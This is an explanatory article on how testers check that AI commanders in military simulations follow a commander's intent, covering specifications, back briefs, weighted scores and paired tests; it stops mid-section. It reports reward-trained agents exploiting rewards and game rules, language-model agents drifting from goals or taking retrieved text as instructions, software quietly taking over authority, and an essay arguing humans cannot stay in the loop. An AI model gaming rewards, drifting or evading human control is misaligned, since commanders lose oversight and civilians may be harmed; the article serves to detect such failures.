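# Checking AI commanders in military simulation: commander's intent, expert judgement and human oversight

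## What an AI commander does and what has to be checked

An AI commander is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that makes or proposes the decisions of a military commander. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a human prompting each one. Some AI commanders fight only in simulations, where armed forces use them for research, training and trying out plans. Others draft plans for the staffs of real headquarters. In both cases, a human officer gives the agent a task and a few sentences on the operation's purpose, and someone then has to check whether the agent does what the officer meant.

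### Command, control and intent

Military writers divide the running of a force into command and control. Command sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control adjusts those conditions as events unfold. For example, ordering a brigade to relieve a besieged town by Friday is command, and moving a battalion to another road on Wednesday because a flood has closed the first one is control. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) adopt this division in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* because it lets a tester locate where authority passes to a machine.

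The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines control as regulating forces in line with the commander's intent, while NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines it as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Despite the different wording, both tie command to a person. NATO gives it to a member of the armed forces, and the Army holds commanders responsible for everything that happens under them, even when they delegate authority. An AI commander therefore does not hold command in the doctrinal sense. It is called a commander because of the work it does, and an officer remains responsible for the result.

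Armies mostly gave up writing orders that cover every step because such orders go out of date. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, Prussian reformers realized that officers in the field often knew more about a battle than the general staff did. The practice that grew out of this, *Auftragstaktik*, gives a subordinate a goal, resources and a time frame, and lets the subordinate choose the method. The U.S. Army traces its own approach, mission command, to this practice. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* explains that the "why" of a mission endures, while the "how" and the "what" may change as the situation develops.

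The Army's favourite illustration is Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones and made the planned assaults impossible, but the purpose of those assaults, to protect the seaborne landing, still made sense. Small groups cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy they met, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The case shows why a subordinate needs to know the purpose as well as the plan, but it doesn't prove that initiative usually succeeds, because an army picks success stories as its examples.

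The Army limits this freedom in air assaults, river crossings and breaches through obstacles, where it keeps tighter control because units need to time their actions closely. Elsewhere, it asks a subordinate who wants to depart from the plan to consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation's coordination, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If time permits, the subordinate reports first. But when orders no longer fit the situation, the Army requires initiative. An AI commander can therefore fail either by leaving the plan for a reason its commander would reject or by sticking to a plan that no longer serves its purpose.

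A commander's intent is the short text that makes such judgements possible. In current Army doctrine it may include:

- the **purpose**, meaning the broader reason for the operation and how it serves the higher commander's intent;
- the **key tasks**, the things the force as a whole must do, each with its own reason;
- the **end state**, the conditions that the commander wants to exist when the operation ends, for the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and civilians.

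The Army suspects any intent longer than a brief paragraph of being too long, and wants soldiers two levels down to remember it. (NATO's lexicon reserves "end state" for a political and strategic statement, so a multinational test team should settle early which sense it means.)

In the invented case of the besieged town, the brigade commander might write: *Keep the town's hospital working until the main army arrives. Hold one supply route open so that medicine gets through daily, and hold the ridge so that enemy guns cannot reach the hospital. At the end the hospital has thirty days of supplies, we control the ridge, and residents can move about safely.* If a flood cuts the road, a subordinate can switch to boats, because the text doesn't require lorries. A subordinate who seized the hospital's ambulances to carry ammunition to the ridge would be carrying out the key task of holding it, but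 would defeat the purpose of keeping the hospital working.

In an April 1864 letter that the Army reprints, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" and asked for his plan. Sherman's reply restated the task and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The reprinted instructions do not include this condition. Sherman worked it out from Grant's wish to have all parts of the army act together, and testers hope to find roughly this ability in an AI commander.

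### Courses of action, wargames and simulations

To turn the commander's intent into a plan, a staff first develops several courses of action. Each is an option for carrying out the mission that the staff can develop into a detailed plan. For the town, one course of action might be to run convoys up the valley at night, and another might be to clear the ridge first and move supplies by day. The staff analyses and compares the options, and the commander picks one.

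Much of the analysis happens in wargames. NATO defines a wargame as an exercise in which people play out a conflict where it is safe to fail, making decisions and dealing with the consequences. In the planning version, players work through cycles of friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction. After each cycle, subject matter experts give their views and a referee determines the conclusions, which become the starting point for the next cycle.

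A staff rarely has time to play a whole campaign, so NATO offers three ways to divide it, each with a known weakness. Playing it phase by phase suits the way people think, but players can focus too much on one phase and lose sight of the design of the operation. A second option is to play only the actions that bring about decisive conditions, the circumstances that give a commander a marked advantage. This takes less time and produces measurable outcomes, but players may neglect the enemy's most likely or most dangerous actions. Playing area by area works for large regions but hides how events in one area affect another. These weaknesses also apply to tests of AI commanders. For example, an agent's success in the phases chosen for play doesn't show how it would perform in the others.

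A computer combat simulation moves the units, works out which of them can see each other and calculates losses from programmed rules. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes wargames, which are largely manual, from simulators, which are automated and aim at realism, and computer games, which use simulated conflict as entertainment. These categories have since become less distinct because AI agents now play sides that people used to play, and "wargame" now commonly covers both manual games and computer simulations.

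Goecks and colleagues also set out what a simulator needs for an AI to learn in it. A program must be able to read the state of the battle and send orders. The simulation must run faster than real time, on many computers at once, with randomly varied starting conditions, and represent terrain, visibility, communications and weapons realistically. They found no simulator that met every requirement as it stood, so they modified the commercial science fiction game *StarCraft II* to simulate a brigade-sized attack, and did similar work in a military simulator called OpSim. Speed and realism conflict here, so a test result from a fast, simplified battle needs a separate argument before anyone applies it to a real one.

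### Four jobs for an AI

A *simulated commander* gives orders to simulated forces. Goecks and colleagues trained an "artificial commander" to lead a blue force against a red one, and in their scenarios it outperformed both human players and a doctrine-based baseline. Because the forces are simulated, such an agent's mistakes do only indirect harm. Officers who train against an AI that plays the enemy badly learn the wrong lessons, and a staff that tests its plan against such an AI may trust a bad plan.

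A *planning assistant* proposes courses of action to a real staff. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded to a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. Thunderforge is meant to draft operation plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically, at first for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is also meant to present commanders with options, and the U.S. Air Force has tried AI planning aids alongside its own planners. The commander still chooses, but from a list that the machine generated, and it is hard to notice that an option was left out if nobody else was looking for it.

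A *coordinator between headquarters* passes direction down and reports up, and shifts resources. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that links the strategic, operational and tactical levels of a campaign. It turns high-level objectives into specific guidance and reorders priorities without waiting for a request, while its component agents exchange summaries in ordinary language. Reordering priorities is control in the sense above, so in their scenario some authority moves to the software without any officer having decided to hand it over.

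An *umpire* decides what a move in a wargame achieved, which is called adjudication. NATO gives this work to a human referee, with expert advice, and combat simulations do part of it by formula. A language model can now adjudicate too, by reading a description of a move and writing out the consequences. An umpire has no side, so it has no commander's intent to carry out, but its mistakes affect how other agents are judged. If it wrongly rules that a reckless attack succeeded, the agent that ordered the attack will look better than it is.

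How much checking an agent needs depends on its authority to act as well as its job. Drinkall separates chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act. A coordinator that drafts messages for an officer to send is a much smaller risk than one that sends them itself, even if the software is otherwise identical.

### Two kinds of agent, and how each misses the intent

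Engineers build AI commanders in two main ways. The older one is reinforcement learning, or trial and error on a reward. The agent starts out acting more or less at random in a simulation. A program scores what happens, and the agent adjusts itself so that actions which led to high scores become more likely, often over millions of simulated steps. What it learns to maximise is usually a discounted sum of rewards:

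$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value when γ is 0.99 but only about 35% when γ is 0.9, so at the lower setting the agent's choices depend mostly on near-term rewards.

Such an agent is not given the commander's intent. It learns only from the reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no effect on what it learns. Suppose the designer of the hospital scenario awards a point for each lorry that arrives and deducts one for each lorry lost. The best policy may then be to send half-empty lorries on many short, safe trips, because the reward doesn't count the medicine delivered. Goecks and colleagues report a similar worry from Walsh and others, who noted that AI agents regularly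 exploit the fixed, well-defined rules of the games they train on, a kind of rule that is rare in real war.

Less visible settings can also affect how an agent fights. Goecks and colleagues also describe work by Boron and Darken, who trained agents to attack a static defender in small simulated engagements. Changing the discount factor alone could shift the learned behaviour from one principle of war to another. A commander's intent doesn't specify a discount factor, so whoever sets it is deciding part of the intent, probably without knowing it.

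The newer kind of agent is built on a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. By itself, the model only responds to the input it is given. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by calling it repeatedly, storing notes for it, and giving it tools such as map databases, sensor feeds and links to other command systems. The agent may also hand parts of the work to copies of itself. This agent does read the commander's intent in the commander's own words, and an officer can give it a new intent in a minute, whereas a reward-trained agent would usually need retraining.

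The agent can misread the text at the start or drift from its goals later. Drift is a change in what an agent pursues that its commander did not order and would not approve. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals under pressure from the environment, in long contexts or over extended deliberation. Memory can contribute to drift, because an agent may treat its own earlier guesses as observations. Tools can too, because the model may mistake text in a retrieved document for an instruction. Because each step shapes the next, two staffs that give the same agent the same problem can receive different plans.

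Drift is awkward to test because it can look exactly like good judgement. In the coordination scenario, the agent may move a unit because new intelligence justifies it or because the agent has misunderstood the commander, and the order is the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues inferred most of these difficulties from how agents work and how testers test. They ran no experiments of their own, so how often the difficulties would arise in a real headquarters is still unknown.

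The two kinds overlap, since developers also use rewards when they train language models. But a tester looking for a fault in a reward-trained agent starts with the reward and the simulation, while a tester checking a language-model agent starts with how it interpreted the intent and everything it has read, stored and done since.

### Verification, validation and experts

In military testing, *verification* checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, and *validation* checks whether the system matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. A simulation can pass verification and still fail validation. If its design calls for lorries to lose 40% of their speed on wet roads, verification confirms that the program slows them by 40%, and validation checks whether real lorries slow down that much.

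Verification and validation apply to the AI commander as well as to the simulated world around it. Verification might confirm that the AI never issues orders to units outside its authority. Validation checks whether its decisions match what the human commander wanted. No specification can settle that completely, because the human commander wrote the intent to cover situations that nobody could specify.

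Experts judge the behaviour under test. An expert, short for subject matter expert, is a person whose military experience qualifies them to do so. That experience has to be relevant, since years in logistics do not equip someone to assess air defence. Expertise matters even in small tasks. According to the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, an AI tool based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual, and the person writing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject.

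Simulated behaviour has *face validity* when experts watch it and judge that it looks right. This is the easiest form of validation, but a weak one. The paratroopers in Sicily would have looked like a force falling apart on a map display, though they were doing what their commanders needed. A drifting agent may issue tidy, conventional orders that any instructor would approve. Expert judgement is still essential when there is no correct answer to compare behaviour with, but the experts need to know the commander's intent and see why the agent acted, as well as what it did.

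### Three questions

The work of checking an AI commander comes down to three questions, and a good answer to one does not supply the others.

*Did it understand the intent?* The agent understands the intent if it can restate the purpose, say what would count as failure, and apply both to a situation that the text does not mention, as Sherman did. "Understand" in this sense need not imply anything about a mind.

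Evidence that an agent acted on the commander's intent has to come from its decisions. An agent can explain an intent perfectly and then give orders that ignore it, and an agent trained on rewards may offer no explanation at all. The evidence has to cover many runs and include situations where following the plan and following the purpose lead to different orders.

*Can a human stop it when it does not?* Somebody must notice the error and have the authority and time to intervene. Richard and colleagues say testers commonly take this for granted, but they do not assess it themselves because it depends on the operator as much as on the machine. In the opinion essay *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) argues that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose because AI will fight faster than people can think. Lacey assumes that AI systems will reach human level at every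 cognitive task, and does not address whether today's planning assistants, which work with staffs over hours or days, leave enough time for review. If Lacey is right about speed, the first two questions matter more, because a human commander who cannot intervene during the fight can rely only on the intent given beforehand.

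## Stating the commander's intent so that it can be tested

Before a tester can mark an AI commander's decisions against the commander's intent, someone has to turn that intent from a paragraph of prose into statements that a run can show to be true or false. A run is one play of the simulation from start to finish.

In an invented example, a brigade commander whose staff is trying out an AI commander gives the AI this order: *Take both bridges intact by 06:00 so that the division can cross. Hold them until noon. Fire no artillery within 500 metres of the hospital.* A tester writing a marking scheme for this order would struggle to define "intact", even though most officers would call the order clear.

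### From an order to a specification

The tester uses the purpose to define "intact". The division has to cross, so the bridge must be able to carry a tank, and the tester writes down a load, say 70 tonnes. The order contains no explicit end state, so the tester drafts one and takes it to the commander, who may want to add to it, for example by requiring that enemy guns be pushed out of range of the crossing.

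The order specifies two tasks, taking the bridges and holding them. It omits a third that any engineer would think of, which is removing the demolition charges that the enemy has probably fixed to the spans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) makes a distinction that helps testers. A program can extract the higher commanders' intent and the specified tasks from the written order, while inferred tasks depend on the commander's own judgement. "Higher" covers two levels, so the brigade's AI also needs to know what the division and corps commanders want. The paper asks for more precision in this analysis than in any other stage of planning, because mistakes here produce flawed courses of action. For example, an agent that overlooks the charges may plan an attack on a bridge that the enemy will have destroyed before the brigade arrives.

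The time limits are ambiguous. "By 06:00" could mean that the first soldiers must be on the bridges by then or that the first tank must be able to cross, which might be an hour later because the charges have to be cleared first. The hospital rule could also restrict either where shells land or where guns are positioned. Both readings make sense, the second because guns placed beside a hospital draw return fire onto it.

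After a talk with the commander, the specification might look like this:

| Part | Version that a tester can check | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| End state | At noon both bridges carry 70 tonnes and the brigade holds both banks | How much of the division should be across by then |
| Tasks | Seize both bridges, remove the charges, defend the crossing | Any useful task that nobody thought of |
| Time limits | Both bridges open to tanks by 06:00 and in the brigade's hands until 12:00 | Why noon, and so whether to stay longer if the division is late |
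| Restriction | No gun or mortar fires from, or aims at, a point within 500 metres of the hospital | Whether bombs or tank fire, which the order never mentions, are acceptable there |
| Order of priority | Undamaged bridges first, then holding them, then the 06:00 deadline | How long a delay the commander would accept to save a bridge |

Engineers can compress this further with a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. If □ means "at all times", or at all times within an interval written beside it, much of the order fits on one line:

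$$\Box\,\neg F \;\wedge\; \Box_{[06:00,\,12:00]}\,(B_1 \wedge B_2)$$

*F* is true whenever the brigade breaks the artillery rule, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are each true while the brigade holds the corresponding bridge in usable condition. A program can check the formula against the log of a run without human judgement. But the formula gives the same result for a brigade that loses a bridge at 11:58 as for one that never reaches the river. It also omits the purpose, "so that the division can cross", which a subordinate needs most when one of the bridges is destroyed.

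Some phrases cannot be turned into a testable statement as written. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which tested automatic translation on aerospace requirements, found that the most common failures came from ambiguous wording or missing context, typically where a requirement did not say when an action should happen. "As soon as possible" has no formal definition, and a better prompt cannot fix this, because the writer never chose a time limit. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft rendezvous, the language model fills in only the fields that the operator's command explicitly supports and leaves the rest blank. It would be sensible for an AI commander to do the same and ask the officer about the blanks, because a guess would look just like part of the order.

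### Programs that read intent

Doing this by hand for every order takes time that a staff may not have, so researchers have tried to automate it. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, used the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. They recruited 230 people online. Each participant saw where two opponents had placed their troops and then placed 14 of their own. They then rated six fixed goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, from −100 to 100, picked up to eight constraints, and described their strategy in ordinary language. This produced 1,053 descriptions, averaging 99 words, each paired with the writer's own ratings and constraints, which served as the correct answers.

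The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters (tiny by today's standards), to recover the goals and constraints from the description and the troop placements. The model had to pick one of five rating bands for each goal and choose constraints from a list of 190. Because a thousand examples is not many, they first trained it on 4,000 artificial ones built from templates.

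The researchers held back 30 examples for the test. They gave each of 114 new participants a tutorial, one worked example and three descriptions to interpret, which produced 270 usable responses. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received the same information in a prompt of about 1,000 words.

| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
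| Human participants | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model's lead over both rivals was statistically significant on both measures, but its scores were modest. It got fewer than half the goals right, and the human participants did only a little better than the 1.2 goals expected from picking bands at random. The constraint score may overstate everyone's accuracy, because the paper's own illustration counts a correctly empty slot as a hit. The human baseline is also weak for military purposes, because the participants were online workers, none of whom took part as an officer, and they had seen one worked example while the model had trained on about a thousand. Tambwekar and colleagues add that participants chose their goals and constraints before describing them, which may have pushed them towards the menu's vocabulary. The study tested only translation, so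 it doesn't show that an agent given the recovered goals would have played as the author wanted.

They suggest that the goal scores were poor because participants did not share a scale, so one person's 60 could be another's 90. Officers asked to rate the importance of a deadline out of 100 for a specification would probably have the same trouble. The troop placements also helped the model, most clearly with constraints, where accuracy fell by about three percentage points without them. The placements carried information about participants' intent that their descriptions had left out.

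Language models have since made the reading much easier. A developer no longer needs a thousand labelled examples, because a current model can work from a description of the output format. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested how well leading models turn informal goals for testing video games into PDDL, a language that automated planners can execute. The models routinely achieved high correctness, although ambiguous wording still caused errors and some models produced false positives or faulty syntax. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes language-model agents that extract each unit's purpose and tasks, then draft the movement and manoeuvre part of an operation order. The paper classes this job as mostly rephrasing, with little ambiguity, so it shows that models can handle the form of an order but is weaker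 evidence that they can work out what a commander left unsaid.

The harder problem now is knowing what the correct answer was. *OrbitTAMP* starts with the specification and uses templates to generate the command from it, in three sets of 100 commands, so the correct answer is known exactly. This is a clean test of reading, but the generated commands contain everything in the specification, unlike a real commander's paragraph. Asking the person who wrote the text, as Tambwekar and colleagues did, gives a messier standard to check against but tests something more relevant.

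The AI commander under test shouldn't write the key used to check it. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a planning system for farm robots in which one language model writes the plan and another writes the formal specification for checking it. If a single model wrote both and misread the farmer, it would make the same mistake in each, and the plan would pass the check. Two models can still share a misreading, particularly of a phrase that also misleads people, so the human commander has to see the specification too.

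### The Dutch trial with platoon commanders

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, built a tool that turns an officer's words into a number (*How a machine can understand the command intent*, 2025). They expect future planning systems to try out many courses of action in a simulator. This is useful only if the simulator can distinguish good results from bad ones, which depends on the commander's intent. Staffs had to program that intent by hand, and the researchers wanted commanders to be able to write it freely instead.

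Their tool first analyses the language and grammar of the text to find the relevant information. It then shows the commander its interpretation, partly as a picture. This second step is the back brief, in which a subordinate restates the intent and the plan so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. Finally, the tool derives a measure of effectiveness, a formula that scores each simulated course of action by how well it serves the intent. In the bridge example, the first step would pick out the two crossings, the two times and the hospital, the second might draw them on a map with a 500-metre circle, and the third would turn them into a scoring formula.

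Schadd and colleagues proposed a new quantitative metric for how well a machine understands intent, and they showed the results to platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were positively surprised by the level of understanding and liked being able to check the tool's reading. This part of the evaluation was qualitative, and the abstract gives no number of officers, score or human baseline. The officers' surprise also depends on what they expected. The trial is therefore decent evidence that officers will accept such a tool and find the back brief useful, but it doesn't establish how accurate the tool is. The researchers call the measure of effectiveness a first step. It also needs a separate check, because an officer can approve every symbol on the map and still be unhappy with the formula behind it.

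### Weighted scores and restrictions

The usual way to build such a formula is to give each part of the intent a weight and add up. Suppose a tester gives 0.7 to taking and holding both bridges, 0.2 to being on time and 0.1 to respecting the hospital limit:

$$S = 0.7\,b + 0.2\,t + 0.1\,h$$

Each letter is 1 if the plan achieves that part and 0 if it does not. The first plan shells enemy positions near the hospital and opens the bridges at 05:45, so it scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The second avoids the area and opens the bridges at 07:00, so it scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that maximises *S* will choose the first plan. This choice involves no misreading or arithmetic error, because under these weights a missed deadline lowers *S* by twice as much as a broken hospital limit.

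With a restriction, the tester instead rejects every plan with *h* = 0 and scores the rest on bridges and time alone. This removes the punctual plan before scoring, and the late one wins with 0.7 out of a possible 0.9.

Raising the hospital's weight does not fix the single formula. Any weight above the one for time would be enough for these two plans, but sooner or later respecting the limit will mean losing the bridges, so the hospital's weight has to exceed all the others combined. Suppose it is 0.6, with 0.3 for the bridges and 0.1 for time. A brigade that stays in camp all morning then scores 0.6, which looks respectable in a table of averages. The formula can also still favour a plan that only sometimes breaks the limit. A punctual plan that breaks it in one run out of ten averages 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.94, while a late plan that never breaks it gets 0.9.

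Partial credit causes a problem that is harder to see. Suppose the first set of weights still applies, but the credit for time falls steadily from 1 at 06:00 to 0 at 08:00. The careful plan, which opens the bridges at 07:00, now gets half the credit for time and ties with the punctual plan at 0.9. If it opened them at 06:30, it would win with 0.95, and at 07:30 it would lose with 0.85. Whether shells fall near the hospital then depends on how quickly the credit falls, which the commander has probably never been shown.

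Too many restrictions can rule out every plan. If the commander had made 06:00 a restriction too, neither plan would be allowed. The agent should then report that it cannot satisfy the order and name the two conflicting demands, because choosing which one to break is the commander's job. Restrictions should therefore cover only what the commander or the law forbids regardless of the gain. The law of war protects the hospital itself, while this commander added the 500-metre margin, which the AI has no authority to shrink.

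The agent must also be able to obey a restriction. Shells scatter, so an agent that uses artillery cannot guarantee where every round will land, but it can always obey a rule about aim points. If rounds from these guns stray by up to 100 metres, a tester who wants none to land inside the 500-metre circle should forbid aim points within 600 metres of its centre.

Weights are still useful for things the commander is willing to trade, and asking the commander to choose between options is a better way to find them than asking for ratings. For example, one could ask the commander whether raising the chance of saving both bridges from 70% to 80% is worth an hour's delay. Under the formula with partial credit, the better odds add 0.07 and the delay subtracts 0.1, so waiting scores lower. If the commander would gladly wait, the weights are wrong. A strict ranking of priorities has the opposite fault,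 because it would justify five hours' delay for a 1% better chance of an undamaged bridge.

### The back brief as a test of understanding

Human subordinates misread orders too, so armies use back briefs. Right after receiving an order, a subordinate repeats what the commander wants and why. After some planning, the subordinate explains how the unit will do it. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* describes a similar procedure, the confirmation brief, in which the commander learns how a subordinate has understood the intent and the staff looks for gaps in the plan and conflicts with others' plans.

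An AI commander can do the same, but a fluent paraphrase is weak evidence of understanding because language models paraphrase well. The back brief should therefore include things that the order did not. The tester can ask the agent what result it would count as failure, which tasks it has inferred, what it has left blank and what it would give up first if it could not do everything. It also helps to reword the order and check whether the agent's answers stay the same. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) includes this consistency in its definition of understanding.

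For the bridges, suppose the agent replies that it will hold the crossing until noon or until the division has crossed, whichever is later. That seems a thoughtful reading of the purpose, but the commander corrects it because a second brigade takes over at noon and the first has to be on the road by 12:30, which the agent could not have known from the order. The agent also reports that it has treated mortars as artillery, and the commander agrees. The tester records the first item as a gap in the order and the second as a correct inference, and adds both to the specification. If the agent had missed the 06:00 deadline or made up a third bridge, the tester would record a fault in the agent. If these categories are not kept separate, the agent gets blamed for vague orders or the commander for the agent's errors.

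*Types of Rehearsals*, from the U.S. Army's lessons-learned series on human units, rates clarifying the commander's intent among the best benefits of a back brief, but warns that a back brief uncovers fewer problems than a rehearsal in which people physically act out the plan. Even so, 38% of the task forces at the Army's combat training centres rehearsed only by back brief.

### What stays unwritten

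Many officers would object to stating intent in a form that can be tested. A commander leaves the intent open on purpose, and a specification that tried to cover everything would bring back the detailed orders that armies gave up. In these officers' view, the openness is what makes intent useful, and a tester who writes down only what a program can check leaves it out. Researchers have doubts too. In a book on command intent, the Government of Canada (2008) asks whether anyone can measure intent or only describe it, and whether it exists in one person's mind or in a group.

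The objection that no specification will be complete is correct, and it is a good reason to give the agent the commander's original paragraph, including the purpose, rather than the specification. The tester should use the specification to mark what the agent does. But an officer who says that a subordinate has missed the intent is already applying some standard, and much of that standard becomes clear when the officer judges particular cases.

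Worked cases do this deliberately. The tester describes a situation in which the plan no longer fits but the purpose still applies, and the commander writes down what a good subordinate would do before seeing the agent's answer. For the bridges, four cases might be:

- At 05:30 the enemy destroys the northern bridge. *Put everything into saving the southern one and tell division at once.*
- The brigade has both bridges by 04:00 with hardly any losses. *Dig in and clear the far bank, but don't chase the enemy beyond it.*
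- The division will not arrive until 14:00. *Warn the relieving brigade and stay until it is in place.*
- Mortars beside the hospital start hitting troops on the southern bridge. *Move the troops, use smoke and ask me. The limit stands.*

Testers can easily forget the second case because they tend to think of plans that go wrong, but unexpected success also leaves a subordinate without instructions. The fourth case shows whether the agent treats the hospital limit as a restriction even when obeying it puts it at a disadvantage.

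Some experimental evidence supports using cases in this way. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people in a simulated law enforcement task rank possible courses of action, and measured how closely subordinates' rankings matched their leader's. When the mission changed unexpectedly, statements of intent that explained the values behind the priorities produced more agreement than statements that prescribed a preference for specific actions. The subordinates were human and the task was policing, so the result may not hold for an AI commander. Still, it suggests adding a sentence to the order such as "I would rather be late than lose a bridge".

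Two rankings can agree closely overall but differ on the first choice. Spearman's correlation, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other. If the commander and the agent each rank five plans and the agent swaps the top two, the correlation is still 0.9, but the agent would carry out the commander's second choice. A tester should report agreement on the first choice separately, and should record a breach whenever the agent's ranking includes a forbidden plan, however well the rest of the list agrees.

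The tester has to withhold some cases from the agent, because cases it has been shown as examples can't also be used to test it. The answers reflect the judgement of the commander who gave them, and another officer might well answer differently. The same commander may also change an answer after watching a case play out. The tester then has to issue a new version of the specification and mark the earlier runs again, since a decision that passed under the old answer may fail under the new one.

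## Testing in simulation whether the agent follows the intent

Once the tester has a specification and a set of withheld cases to mark the AI commander against, they can put it into a simulated battle. In the bridge example, the agent commands the brigade from midnight until noon. It receives reports from its units, sends them orders and can message the brigade commander. One good run is weak evidence, because the enemy, the weather and the agent's own choices differ from run to run.

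### The order of work

The tester first chooses one version of the agent and keeps it unchanged throughout the test. For a language-model agent, the version includes the model, the developer's instructions, the tools and whatever is in the agent's memory when a run begins. For a reward-trained agent, it is one of the many copies of the network saved during training. In one experiment, Goecks and colleagues evaluated the copy with the highest average reward. This is a normal choice, but it makes the tester more likely to select a copy that scored well because of a fault in the simulator. The simulator and the specification need version numbers too. If any of these parts changes, the earlier results apply to a different system.

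The tester next chooses the situations. Some are drawn at random from the conditions that the brigade might meet, with different river levels, enemy strengths and arrival times for reports. The tester chooses others because they make the intent hard to follow. These include the commander's withheld cases and situations in which breaking a restriction would give the agent an advantage, such as when an enemy headquarters is 300 metres from the hospital. If the hospital limit never stops the agent from doing something it would otherwise do, the absence of violations doesn't show that the agent respects the limit.

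Testers who sort situations by type of order can miss the dangerous ones. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves a maintenance unit between two support areas and then, an hour before the main attack begins, moves the unit screening that attack. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who samples one reassignment may check only the harmless move.

The simulated enemy also needs to vary. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same plans against different opponents in *IFPV*, a system that drafts and tests plans for air attacks. One plan succeeded in 84% of runs against a simple opponent but in only 53% against one that predicted the aircraft's movements.

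The tester then runs each situation many times and checks the whole log of each run as well as its result. Suppose the brigade takes both bridges by 05:50 and holds them until noon. The result is perfect, but the log may show that tanks drove onto the northern bridge twenty minutes before the engineers had removed the charges, and were lucky that it wasn't blown up. A program can check for this with a rule that no tank may drive onto a bridge until its charges have been removed.

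An agent can come close to breaking a restriction without doing so. *Fig* (2026), a system that builds game variants to draw out particular behaviours from AI agents, generates a program that marks each behaviour as present, absent or a near miss, where most of the pattern appears but the decisive step does not happen. If the agent orders its guns to fire beside the hospital and they happen to be out of ammunition, the restriction is kept only by luck, and the tester should record the order. Programs can check definite rules like this one, but people have to assess the rest, perhaps with help from AI judges that need checking themselves.

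The tester investigates every breach, even if the rest of the run went well. Suppose a shell lands 480 metres from the hospital. If the agent aimed 550 metres away, it broke the 600-metre limit on aim points. If it aimed 610 metres away, it obeyed the limit, but the shell strayed 130 metres when the tester had allowed for 100, so the fault lies in the simulator or in the assumed scatter. The tester keeps the breach in the count until the cause is clear. After the agent is repaired, the tester restarts the count from zero with new situations, because an agent adjusted to pass the old ones may have improved only on those.

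### Paired tests: change the intent, then reword it

An agent can do what the commander wanted even if the order had no effect on its decision. For example, most brigades told to take two bridges will attack towards the river, so an agent that always attacks towards the river will appear to follow that order. To find out whether the intent affected the decision, the tester runs the same situation twice and changes only the order.

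Each pair is of one of two kinds. In some, the tester changes the meaning of the intent, and the agent's behaviour should change with it. In others, the tester changes only the words, and the behaviour should stay the same. Some pairs for the bridges might be:

| Situation | First order | Second order | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 05:20 the engineers need another hour to clear the northern bridge | "I would rather be late than lose a bridge" | "I would rather lose a bridge than be late" | The agent waits under the first order and sends tanks across under the second |
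| An enemy battery is firing from 800 metres beyond the hospital | No artillery within 500 metres | No artillery within 1,000 metres | The agent may shell the battery under the first order but not under the second |
| Any | The original order | The same order with its sentences rearranged and "06:00" written as "six in the morning" | No change |

Both kinds of test are necessary. An agent that ignores the order passes every rewording test, because it does the same thing whatever the order is. An agent that reacts to every word passes the tests in which the meaning changes, but may change its plan because someone moved a sentence. The commander should confirm beforehand that a rewording keeps the meaning. "Seize" and "secure", for example, seem interchangeable to a civilian but are different tasks in military doctrine.

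Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the first kind in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*. They trained an agent to play MicroRTS, a small strategy game, while following commands such as "produce heavy units" or "harass the enemy with workers". Each command had a success criterion that a program could measure, and the training target was for the agent to meet it 80% of the time. They then played pairs of games from the same random starting point, changing a command in one game of each pair.

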